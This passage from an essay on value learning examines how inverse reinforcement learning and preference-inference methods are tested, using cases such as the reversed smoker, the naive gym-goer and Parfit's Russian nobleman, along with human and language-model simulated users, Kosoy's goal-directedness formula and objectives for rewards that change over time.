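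Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the rewards inferred from it. For example, with β = 1, someone who values a cigarette 0.01 more than a walk smokes 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less smokes 49.75% of the time. It would take more than 100,000 evenings to tell them apart reliably. Neither person has much at stake, but Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale, so it counts confusing the two as the worst possible error.

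Later papers do not solve the basic problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed planner is wrong, its method still has a well-defined reward function to find, but that function may not be the agent's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the learned rewards will work about as well in new environments as the expert does, if a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. This guarantee is little help with the smoker, whose behaviour fits a reward with the opposite sign to the true one.

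### What would make a pass worth more?

One reply is to assume that people are roughly competent. This excludes the reversed agents, and Skalse and Abate's result on Boltzmann choice makes the assumption precise by showing that the learner finds the optimal policy if people take the best action more often than any other single action. That condition may well hold for someone choosing a route to work, but not for the smoker who smokes on 90% of evenings and would be better off walking. The assumption therefore fails in just the cases that interested the philosophers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes it for people who are still learning a task, without requiring them to be noisily optimal throughout.

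Learning from tasks with known rewards requires no theory of the planner. Shah and colleagues used such tasks to fit a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises a person's behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any given state. They report nearly the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method can also learn from gestures, which aren't attempts to get the reward.

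The network could also learn to infer the rewards of reversed agents, if all the people in its training examples were reversed. If half of them were, it would minimise its squared error by predicting a reward of 0 everywhere, because the average of R and −R is 0. If a tenth were, it would predict 0.8 × R, which has the right sign for nine people out of ten. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible guess, but only if people behave in the same way in training and in use. So a good score supports trusting the learner with people who resemble those in the examples. An experimenter can supply known rewards by asking volunteers to move a robot arm to a target, but people may plan differently when they are craving a cigarette.

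A designer can test for this kind of change by holding out whole types of planner from training. For example, the learner might train on naive, myopic and overconfident agents, then be tested on agents whose planner switches off when a bell rings. The held-out planner needs to differ from the training planners in more than a setting. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for problems such as seismic imaging, avoids the inverse crime by testing on data from less accurate versions of the simulation used in training. In one set of tests, this changed the measurements by up to 10% but left the underlying physics the same. The equivalent for a value learner would be changing an agent's horizon from five steps to seven.

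Hong and colleagues came closer to a real change of planner when they simulated Lunar Lander players who hadn't finished learning the game. Those players made mistakes because they had practiced too little, not because their Bellman update had been altered, and the error in the inferred reward still grew only gradually. A result like this is better evidence than passing a test with a shared planner, especially if someone other than the learner's designer writes the held-out agents. But no learner could pass if the held-out agents included the reverses of agents it had trained on, so someone still has to decide which planners are fair to include.

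The last option is to let the learner inspect the agent's internal algorithm. A learner that could read a simulated agent's code would see whether the agent looked three steps ahead or followed a list of actions, and could rule out the planner that ignores its input. Real people are harder to inspect. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on mental processes that an IRL algorithm never observes.

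Even complete access to an agent's code might not show which outcomes it wants and which it wants to avoid. A satnav stores the travel time of each route and picks the route with the lowest number. We read those numbers as amounts to minimize, not as rewards that the satnav fails to maximize. A learner that read the reversed smoker's code in the same way would conclude that this smoker wants the same things as the original smoker. The designer gave the reversed smoker the opposite rewards and would have to mark this answer wrong, although it is hard to say what fact about the agent the learner has missed.

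## Can people or language models supply the right answer instead?

The reversed smoker wants the opposite of what the original smoker wants only because the designer decided so. To avoid relying on such a decision, a researcher could ask people to judge what an agent wants, pay people to pursue a goal the researcher has chosen, or have a language model play a person with a hidden list of preferences.

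### Asking people what an agent wants

Evans and colleagues used human judges to check what their program inferred about the walkers who passed the doughnut shop. They asked a pilot group to explain the walks, picked four of the most common explanations, and had 120 other people rate each one from 1 to 3. Temptation got the highest ratings. It was less popular among the volunteers who wrote their own explanations, but unlike the raters, they had not been told what the walker knew or about the walker's earlier trips.

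The judges reasonably took the information into account. But an experimenter who treats their verdict as the right answer has partly chosen that answer by deciding what to tell them.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips for which the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of them, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. The reported 95% margin was 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The margin also looks too small. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is the standard error, and the 95% margin would be about 14 points.

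Even a perfect match between the two figures would be hard to interpret, because one is a probability and the other is a share of people. If all 50 people had thought the café was 59% likely and named the more likely option, all 50 would have named the café. The 54% could have come from 27 people who were sure of the café and 23 who were sure of the doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues trusted human judges in simple, familiar situations. They wanted another standard because they hoped to build systems that go beyond those situations and help people whose values are complex and whose choices are far from optimal.

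Human judges have a smaller role in *AGENT*, a benchmark of 3D animations by Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021). The designers randomly assign each animated agent a preference for some objects over others, and people only check the result. Each trial begins with one or more videos of the agent. It might climb a medium-height wall to reach one object but give up on another behind a wall of the same height. A test video then shows the agent choosing between the two objects. A learner has to rate the video as more surprising when the agent goes for the object it likes less.

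The benchmark has 9,240 videos in 3,360 trials. Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate 240 of the test trials for surprise, ten to a trial. The average rating was higher for every surprising video than for its unsurprising counterpart, and a single person's ratings matched this ordering 91% of the time. A learner with a built-in model of planning and physics scored 96%, and a neural network without one scored 86%. When the test used a kind of scenario missing from the training data, the learner with the built-in model still scored 94%, but the neural network fell to 74%.

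The human ratings are good evidence that the designers' idea of consistent behaviour matches most people's. But these agents have no biases, and the benchmark treats inefficient or inconsistent behaviour as surprising. If a video showed Alice walking to the café twice and then turning into the doughnut shop, the benchmark would count it as surprising. A learner could get full marks without being able to explain why anyone would do that.

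People can judge any case described to them, including the smoker who says they want to quit. But people disagree about this smoker, and a majority vote wouldn't settle what the smoker wants. A learner that matched the vote would have learned what most people think about smokers.

### Paying people to pursue a known goal

Experimental economists can use payments to set what a participant values. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind this method, called induced value. If an experimenter promises a participant $5 for every token they bring back, each token is worth $5 to that person, whatever they think of tokens. The theory assumes that people always want more money, so someone choosing freely between two options that differ only in payment will take the one that pays more.

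This tests a value learner on a real human planner whose reward function is known. The experimenter still can't choose the participant's biases, but the test avoids the inverse crime because the learner's designer can't have copied the planner from the simulation.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people earned two cents a point for crossing a coloured grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either harmless or deducted 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. A learner guessed from a person's crossing which of the eight that person had been given. Some participants earned points only for their own crossing. Others knew that a second person would learn from watching them, and that they would get this person's points as a bonus.

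People who know that someone is learning from them may act differently. Suppose a path over grass and a path over pavement are equally short, and a learner wants to know whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker will take the grass half the time, while someone trying to teach will always take it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the learner starts from even odds and sees a person take the pavement. It should then give a probability of one third that grass is allowed if it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, and zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. If grass is allowed and the person is an ordinary walker, a learner that assumes a teacher will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

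Milli and Dragan prove that a learner never does better by mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher than by making the opposite mistake. The proof assumes only that a learner that takes people at face value does at least as well with people who try to teach as with people who don't. The data agreed with this result. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the learner that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that took them at face value, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

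Simulated teachers would not have shown this, because if they had followed the learner's model exactly, a learner with that model could not have done worse on average than one without it. The model was good by the usual standard, since it fitted the human data and predicted people's moves fairly well. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which does more harm to a learner that relies on teaching than to one that does not. Letting the learner estimate how much each person was teaching did not change its performance.

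With a known reward, researchers can also test theories of the planner directly. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid. The game awarded $50 for reaching the destination, deducted $50 for hitting a sheep, and charged a small amount for each stretch of road. Participants then chose between pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues used these choices to compare the usual theory, that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, with their own, that people prefer the clip with less regret relative to the best possible driving.

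On 1,812 answers from 50 people, the usual theory had a log loss of 0.62 and the regret theory 0.57. Guessing would have scored 0.69, so even the better theory removed less than a fifth of the uncertainty about people's answers. With large amounts of data, learners based on either theory inferred rewards that led to nearly perfect driving. With less data, the regret learner did so more often. The usual theory had an advantage in this comparison, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, the learner based on the usual theory drove worse than a van moving at random.

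Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, reasoning that they hadn't understood the task or weren't paying attention. They were surely right in most cases. But the exclusion shows that the assigned reward is the right answer only for people who adopt it, and an experimenter has to judge from people's behaviour whether they have.

People can also express an assigned preference in words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, paired up online workers for a flight-booking game. One worker received random weights for eight features of a flight, such as its price and airline, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other tried to book the right flight, and both earned points for a correct booking.

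The learner in this study uses both which flight a person asks for and how they ask for it. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when they could have said "the expensive flight" probably cares more about the airline than the price. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games and tested the learner on the 91 games in which the workers had communicated best. Given new sets of three flights, the learner picked the best one for the person 59.1% of the time. It was right 52.8% of the time when it considered only which flight the person had asked for, and a blind guess would be right 33% of the time. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would have given 60.2%.

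Because the weights were random, some workers were given preferences that few travellers have, and one wrote that "paying more is important". This stops a learner from scoring well just by assuming that everyone likes cheap flights. But the workers had held these preferences for only a few minutes, and they may describe their own quite differently. Lin and colleagues suggest studying people's real preferences next, but nobody would then have the weights to check the answers against.

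Paying participants works well for testing cases of false belief. An experimenter could give them an out-of-date map, let them walk to a shop that has closed, and check the learner's answer against what the shop would have paid them.

Broken plans are harder to produce. If participants receive all their money at the end of the session, no reward in the game is more immediate than any other, so even a steep hyperbolic discounter has no reason to abandon a plan halfway. The experimenter could create real temptation by offering an amusing video alongside a dull paid task. But what the participant wants then depends partly on how much they enjoy the video and dislike the task, and the experimenter doesn't know either amount. Someone who stops working to watch the video may be giving in to temptation, or may value ten minutes of fun more than a dollar.

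An experimenter can't give someone a compulsion by paying them. Someone paid to press a button whenever a bell rings has an ordinary reason to press it. The experimenter could instead recruit smokers and pay them $20 for each day they don't smoke. The payment adds a known amount to the value of not smoking, but the rest of the smoker's reward function remains unknown. A smoker who forgoes the $20 may be compelled to smoke, or may value smoking that day at more than $20.

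### Language models with hidden preferences

A designer can also list preferences in a prompt and have a language model play a person who has them. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o one to three preferences and a question to ask. Another language model, acting as the assistant, could ask this simulated user up to ten questions, which the user answered truthfully. After each reply, the assistant proposed an answer to the user's original question, and a second copy of GPT-4o judged whether that answer satisfied all the user's preferences.

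Across this task and two others, a summarising task and a guessing game, the assistants succeeded in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the topic and on how much was hidden. They generally did worse as the number of preferences rose. All four assistants were small models that are well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The measure is also quite lenient, since an assistant passes if its answer happens to suit the user, even if it never discovered the preference.

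In one example, a simulated user was looking for restaurants in Mumbai, and the designers had planted a single preference, to avoid spicy food. One assistant discovered this with its third question. Another asked first about regional dishes and festivals, and needed five questions. The user also told the first assistant that they especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, and told the second that they were curious about the cooking of Maharashtra. GPT-4o made up these extra tastes during the conversations, and the judge ignored them.

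Researchers now use such simulated users to train assistants as well as to test them. *PB-GRPO* (2026) uses 128 simulated people with 32 kinds of hidden preference, such as wanting a patient listener instead of solutions. Four people share each preference but differ in their situation and way of talking, so an assistant can't just learn that anxious people want advice. Each person's description also lists what an assistant could do to please or annoy them.

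### Does the prompt control what the model chooses?

A simulated agent's planner uses only the reward function its designer wrote into the code, but a language model given a preference in a prompt may not act on that preference alone. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether changing one preference leaves the others unchanged. They told language models to play a person who either seeks or avoids risk, and asked whether this person would use a bright orange phone case or a grey one. The person's attitude to risk should not affect the answer.

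They counted a choice as affected if switching the attitude to risk changed the probability of either option by more than 15 percentage points. Some tests used a preference about time instead of risk, and sounds or layouts instead of colours. When the prompt described the person as having a clear preference about the colours, sounds or layouts, such as a strong liking for muted colours, the switch affected at most 3.6% of the 477 test cases in any of five models. When the prompt described the person as having no such preference, the switch affected between 37.7% and 76.3% of cases.

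The models usually reported correctly that the person had no preference, so they hadn't misread the prompt. Ren and colleagues traced the models' internal attention and found that the influence came in mostly while a model was comparing the options, when it attended to the description of the person's attitude to risk. Blocking this step reduced the unwanted effect by 72% to 88%, but it also weakened the intended effect of risk attitude on choices about risk. A stated liking for muted colours outweighed the influence without removing it.

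This can distort an experiment's results. Ren and colleagues simulated investment decisions in which people with no colour preference chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. When the volatile fund's brochure had a vivid colour and the stable fund's a muted one, risk-seekers chose the volatile fund 95 percentage points more often than risk-avoiders did. When the colours were swapped, the difference fell to 69.5 points. Three of the five models caused this drop, while the other two showed little effect or a slightly opposite one.

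The five models are fairly small, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and the best current models may do better. But the problem is serious for anyone who uses planted preferences as the right answer. A designer who tries to create two simulated people that differ only in their attitude to risk may get two that also differ in their taste in colours. A learner that detected the second difference would be right about how they choose, but the designer would mark it wrong.

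Asking models for numbers raises a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied language models' estimates of how much a described person would pay for things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers broke rules like this enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

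Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, controls choices more firmly than a prompt does. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of options. For each pair, the researchers calculated the difference in utility under the preference they wanted to plant, and trained the model to choose with log odds that matched this difference, which is the Boltzmann rule. They could then recover the planted preference from the model's choices with high precision. But the training also plants an ordinary noisy planner. The result therefore has much in common with the simulated agents that researchers could already build in a few lines of code.

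A hard case needs a flawed planner as well as a set of wants, and language models don't reliably have human flaws. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews several studies in which language models behaved more like the rational agents of economic theory than like people. A model may need a detailed description of a person before it shows loss aversion or status quo bias (a tendency to leave things as they are). *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) proposes writing the measured traits of real people into these descriptions.

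In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), researchers prompted models to act like humans but didn't mention biases in the prompt. The models mostly failed to reproduce the effect, or lack of effect, of a mentally demanding conversation on people's status quo bias. They came closer when the prompt explicitly asked for the biases, but then the designer is still building in the bias, using words. A prompt such as "You tend to give in to temptation" doesn't specify how strong the temptation is or whether the person foresees it, and the designer of a hyperbolic agent has to decide both.

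A language model can at least play any hard case that a designer can describe, including Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Suppose the prompt describes someone who smokes every evening, hates it and can't stop. If the simulated smoker answers truthfully, an assistant can pass the test by asking whether they want to quit. The test is easy only because the designer has given the smoker a clear and honest view of their own wants, which a real smoker may not have.

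The designer could make the test harder by telling the model to play a smoker who denies having a problem. The assistant would have to recognize the problem despite the denial. But if the assistant and the model learned from much the same text, they may have the same idea of how an addict in denial talks. This would be another inverse crime, and it would be harder to detect because nobody has written the shared assumption down.

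Comparing simulated people with real ones is a partial safeguard. *PrivacySIM* (2026) compares them on decisions about sharing personal data, using the answers of 200 people from each of five earlier studies. These decisions are themselves a hard case, because some people say they are worried about their privacy and share their data anyway. The comparison can show whether a model playing a worried person shares as much as worried people do, but not whether those people wanted to share, because the studies recorded only their answers.

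## Can these environments test a mathematical definition of what a person wants?

An algorithm can fail a test because it has too little data or computing power. Shah and colleagues' learned planners, for example, lost about ten points just because they used a small neural network. A mathematical definition of what a person wants is supposed to give the right answer when data and computing power are unlimited, so a shortage of either can't explain a wrong answer.

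The designer of a simulated agent can test a definition without a learner. The designer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. In a small enough world, the designer can work out by hand which values the definition assigns to the agent. If these differ from the values the designer planted, either the definition is wrong or the planted values aren't what the agent wants.

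Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, has proposed a definition of this kind. Under this definition, an agent has a particular utility function if the function is simple and few random policies would score as well on it as the agent does. A utility function here assigns a number to a whole course of events, such as the sum of the rewards. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said she wanted the theory to include humans because she might use it to formalise value learning, so it seems fair to test it on human hard cases.

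### The formula

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, measure how well an agent serves a given goal by

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr over π ∼ ξ of [ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ) ]

- G is the program that makes up the agent, ⌜G⌝ is its code, and G\* is the policy it actually carries out.
- π is another policy, drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ.
- ζ is a prior, which gives a starting probability to each hypothesis about the world.
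- L is a loss function, which is a utility function with its sign reversed. L_pol is the loss to expect from a policy, given ζ.

Pr is therefore the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent. With logarithms to base 2, g is in bits, so g is 0 if every policy would do at least as well and 10 if only about one in a thousand would. In the full theory, the hypotheses also cover which computations the physical world is running, and the theory takes the worst case over sets of probabilities. In a small world with known rules, L_pol can be the ordinary expected loss.

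Kosoy gave a formula for the probability that the agent has utility function U in a talk. *Project proposal*, a post by a team that wanted to test her definition, writes it as

P(U) ∝ 2^( −K(U) + g(G | ξ; ζ, U) )

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, in bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of U, and each extra bit of g doubles it. Kosoy told the team she was fairly optimistic about g, but that the formula for P(U) was only her best guess after thinking briefly.

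### Applying it to the gym

For example, the naive gym-goer wants to be fit, buys a membership and then goes home. Suppose random policies choose each action by tossing a coin. They go home at once with probability 1/2, buy the membership and then go home with probability 1/4, and buy it and exercise with probability 1/4. The table gives the undiscounted value of each outcome under four candidate utility functions.

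| Candidate | Go home | Buy and leave | Buy and exercise | Share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0 | −1 | 13 | All | 0 |
| Planted, with the sign reversed | 0 | 1 | −13 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Likes having the card | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | All | 0 |

The agent gets the worst of the three outcomes by its planted values, so every policy does at least as well as the agent's. If the planted function and the card-lover's are equally complex, the formula makes the card-lover's four times as probable. The planted function is more probable only if the card-lover's takes more than two extra bits to describe, but the card-lover's rewards look simpler, if anything. Even then, indifference would probably rank above the planted function, because it has the same g as the planted function and a very short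 description.

The formula is based on the assumption that agents tend to succeed at what they want. This assumption usually counts against a reward function with the opposite sign to the true one, but here it counts in favour of that function.

Discounting the rewards from the desk doesn't help, because buying and leaving is still the worst outcome. Changing the coin tosses doesn't help either, because the planted function has a g of 0 whatever the baseline. The formula does better with the resolute agent, which exercises, giving the planted function 2 bits. The sophisticated agent goes home at once, which gives the planted function only 0.4 bits, because three-quarters of random policies do at least as well.

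### Would more gyms help?

More visits to the same gym make the result worse. After ten visits, g is still 0 for the planted function but 20 bits for the card-lover's function.

A different gym is more useful. Suppose a second one offers a shorter workout with an immediate utility of −10 instead of −16. Once the naive agent has that card, it values exercising at −10 + 30/2 = 5, so it stays and exercises, for an undiscounted total of 19. Across one visit to each gym, the planted function gets 2 bits and its reverse gets 0.3. The card-lover's function gets 1.2 if any workout is worth −1 to them.

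But a utility function that assigns high utility to exercising in the second gym and leaving the first gets 4 bits. The designer would say this function describes the agent's weakness rather than what it wants. If the exception for the first gym takes more than two bits to describe, the planted function still scores higher overall. After ten visits to each gym, though, the function with the exception gets 40 bits and the planted one at most 20, while the exception takes no more bits to describe than before.

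The definition could instead include a model of the agent's limits, which here are hyperbolic discounting and a mistaken forecast of its own later behavior. For each choice, a designer could count the options that the agent, with those limits, would rate at least as highly as the one it took. At the first gym, the agent takes the option it rates higher both at the desk and with the card in hand, so the planted function gets 2 bits.

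The card-lover's function also gets 2 bits under this model, because the two naive gym-goers behave identically. So the repair produces a tie, which K(U) would have to break. The repair also requires someone to put the right limits into the definition. If the formula allowed any limits that fitted the behaviour, it would allow the reversed planners again.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy thinks that inconsistency over time may require extending the framework, or that a person's earlier and later selves may in effect act as a single agent. The naive gym-goer's two selves don't act as one, because one pays for a workout that the other refuses to do. Kosoy begins with the simplest model, a person as one unified agent, and would give it up only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate.

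### Which random policies?

Coin tosses cause a more general problem, which readers raised in the comments on *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI that infers its user's utility function. If the baseline is uniform and a person makes enough choices, they will count under the formula as wanting to do exactly what they do.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe someone's whole policy, and they make 3,000 choices between two options. A utility function that rewards only this exact behaviour also takes about 1,000 bits to describe and has a g of 3,000, for a net score of 2,000. A genuine preference that takes 100 bits to describe would need a g above 2,100 to beat it, and any habitual mistakes the person makes would lower its g.

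This problem arises because people are predictable, so a short description can cover many choices. One reader argued that it arises no matter how long a description the person's policy needs, because each extra choice among N options adds one symbol to the description and divides the share of matching policies by N. But a symbol that picks one of N options takes log₂ N bits, so the two effects cancel when choices are unpredictable.

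Kosoy and Appel recommend fixing this by making simple policies more probable in the baseline. The person's own policy then has a probability of roughly 2^−1,000. Since that policy always does as well as itself, g can't be much more than 1,000 bits for any utility function. The function that rewards exact imitation therefore has a g of about 1,000 bits, which is offset by the roughly 1,000 bits needed to describe it.

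This is a problem for small test environments. A short program can find the best plan for any stated utility function by trying every plan. The program is only slightly longer than the utility function and the rules of the world combined, so it counts as a simple policy, and it does at least as well as the agent. In a world with simple rules, g therefore can't be much larger than the complexity of the utility function, even for the agent's real goal, and the formula gives little basis for distinguishing a skilled agent from an aimless one.

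Kosoy expects a more realistic version to count computation as well as length, and she describes a related measure that ignores computation as only a toy model. Brute-force search would then be penalized for the computation it uses, so an agent that planned well in a large maze could get credit for doing so. An agent that missed a distant reward because finding it took too much calculation would also be judged less harshly. The gym-goer wouldn't benefit, since comparing three outcomes takes almost no calculation.

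### A simple goal that is nearly right

Another reader of *PreDCA* compared two goals that a person's behaviour might serve about equally well. One is happiness, measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The other is whatever people would call happiness after more thought, which excludes keeping everyone's brain in a vat of pleasant chemicals. The chemical goal is probably simpler. If it is 20 bits simpler and g is the same for both, the formula makes it about a million times as probable as the other.

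The person would presumably refuse the vat, and the formula uses their whole policy, including that refusal. But it evaluates a policy by its expected utility, so a choice the person almost never faces has little effect on g. A designer could build this case as a matched pair with a short and a long reward function, and vary how often the agent faces a choice whose options the two functions rank differently.

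### Whose beliefs go into the formula?

The man who drinks petrol believing it is gin is perhaps a better test than the gym, because nobody will say that he likes petrol. Suppose that, with the same beliefs and planted values as before, he drinks from the unlabelled glass but refuses a second one labelled "petrol", though both contain petrol. The rival hypothesis is that he likes petrol.

If ζ describes the real contents of the glasses, three of the four possible policies do at least as well as his, whether he likes gin or petrol. Both hypotheses therefore get 0.4 bits and differ only in complexity under the formula. If ζ contains his own beliefs, his policy is the single best one for someone who likes gin, so the planted function gets 2 bits, while liking petrol still gets 0.4.

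This result is useful because it shows the designer which version of the definition to keep. But applying that version to a real person requires finding out what they believe. Kosoy's related measure searches for a prior and a utility function together and penalises the complexity of both.

### Has anyone run such a test?

*Project proposal* describes a plan to build model agents, test whether Kosoy's definition fails on them, and eventually base an IRL method on the definition. The post contains no results. Kosoy advised starting with a simpler version of the theory and looking for theorems. One would show that a very capable agent's behaviour almost determines its utility function in the long run. Another would show that a better-informed agent can infer that function and pursue it better than the original agent does.

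*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, offers a different definition. It scores an agent by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given utility function. The measure can use one known utility function or search a set of them. It adapts a method from IRL and applies to causal models and MDPs. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for computing it, prove that it has several desired properties, and demonstrate it in small-scale experiments.

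A simplified version of this idea has the same problem in the gym example. Suppose the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, and the designer can fit its behaviour with any β ≥ 0. Under the planted values, the best fit is β = 0, which makes the agent completely random and gives buying and leaving a probability of 25%. Under the card-lover's values, a large β brings that probability close to 100%. Making the definition computable therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of agents that defeat their own plans.

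### Failures count for more than passes

A definition is a general claim, so one clear counterexample refutes it as stated. The gym comes close to being one, but Kosoy can reasonably reply that the agent's g is too low. She expects utility functions to be well defined only for agents with a high g, and says that there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock. The gym agent's g is at most 2 bits, which makes it close to a rock in this respect. Changing the programming language could also eliminate a two-bit margin. To make the counterexample convincing, a designer would have to put the gym into the life of an agent that is good at most other things, and show that the error remains as that life gets longer.

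Passing a small test is much weaker evidence. The original formula covers every computable utility function, but no program can compute K(U) for every U, so the designer has to list a few candidates and estimate their lengths. A pass shows only that the planted function scored better than the other candidates on that list. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy argued that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory, because a trend may break just beyond the measured range. A definition that has passed on twenty small grids could also fail outside them.

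A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, as happened with one of Kosoy's own. She proposed that if a policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

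## What is lost when a philosophical case becomes a planning model?

Before a designer can give a simulated agent its values, someone has to decide what mistake, if any, the person in the original story is making. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking is a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

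A designer could put a learner in the wife's place and have it decide whether to consent. At least three different simulated husbands would sign the document, ask for the promise and later want the land back.

### One husband, three answer keys

The first husband is time-inconsistent. Losing the land is worth −12 to him when it happens, and having lived by his ideals is worth 20 a decade later. He discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in decades. When he signs, the loss is two decades away, so the plan is worth −12/3 + 20/4 = 1. When the time comes to give the land away, the plan is worth −12 + 20/2 = −2. He foresees this, as the sophisticated gym-goer did, and commits himself in advance. Without discounting, giving the land away is worth 8, so the designer marks "refuse" as the right answer.

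The second husband has a false belief. At both ages he values the gift at 10 if the peasants prosper on the land and −10 if it ruins them, and he values keeping the land at 0. As a young man he thinks they have a 90% chance of prospering, so the gift is worth 8 to him. Two decades of farming convince him that the chance is 20%, which makes the gift worth −6. If the designer stipulates that the older man is right, the wife should consent. In this version, the young man must also falsely believe that any later doubts would come from mixing with other landowners, because if he expected to learn from experience, he would have no reason to bind himself.

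The third husband's values change. The gift is worth 10 to the young man and −10 to the older one, and neither is making a mistake.

| Husband | What changes with age | Right answer for the wife |
|---|---|---|
| Time-inconsistent | How near the loss is | Refuse |
| Mistaken | What he believes about farming | Consent |
| Changed values | What he wants | Depends on which self the designer scores by |

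A learner that tells the wife to refuse passes the first test and fails the second. More data could help it identify which husband it is observing. If someone asked the middle-aged man to sign away another estate he would inherit in twenty years, only the first husband would sign again. If someone showed the young man reliable farm accounts from the future, only the second husband would change his mind. But once the learner has identified the third husband, further observation won't show it what the wife should do.

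The third husband is the one Parfit had in mind. Parfit contrasts the Russian's case with a promise never to give someone cigarettes, even if they beg. That promise still binds when the smoker begs, because addiction clouds judgement, but Parfit asks us to suppose that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgement. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him, just as a general can cancel his own order to ignore later orders. Parfit suggests that the wife may still consider herself bound, because in her eyes the man who could release her is gone. The first husband, who discounts steeply, is much more like the smoker, and he is easy to score because the designer has removed the unclouded judgement that made Parfit's case hard.

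Even the third version leaves a lot out. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away his later self's land. Twenty years would have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the husband's change of heart is like a death, it makes her his widow, but the document gives a say only to his wife. And a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories and character traits, so he probably keeps some right to release her. A simulation with a wife who never changes, and a young man whose wishes govern land he doesn't yet own, has built-in answers to most of these points without any argument for them.

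### Models in which the reward changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, try to represent changes of this kind directly. They add to the ordinary MDP a set of cognitive states, written θ, each with its own reward function. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an AI's action a can change what the person wants as well as what happens in the world. They call a model normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The third husband's case is ambiguous in this sense.

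Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer can't settle what the AI should optimise by making θ part of the ordinary state and going back to a single reward function. A designer who chooses a function that scores the gift at 10 while the man is a socialist and −10 afterwards has already assumed that each self should judge its own years.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have for someone whose wants change. To apply them to the Russian, we can assume that the peasants would hold the land for three decades, and that each decade is worth 10 by the young man's values and −10 by the older man's. We also assume that the wife's decision doesn't affect his values. The model starts on the day he signs.

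| Objective | Whose values count | Advice to the wife |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self, for its own years | Consent |
| Final reward | The last self | Consent |
| Initial reward | The first self | Refuse |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Consent |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self, for its own years, with no influence on his values allowed | Consent |
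| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Consent |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the designer picks | Either |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of which must like the policy at least as much as inaction | Refuse |

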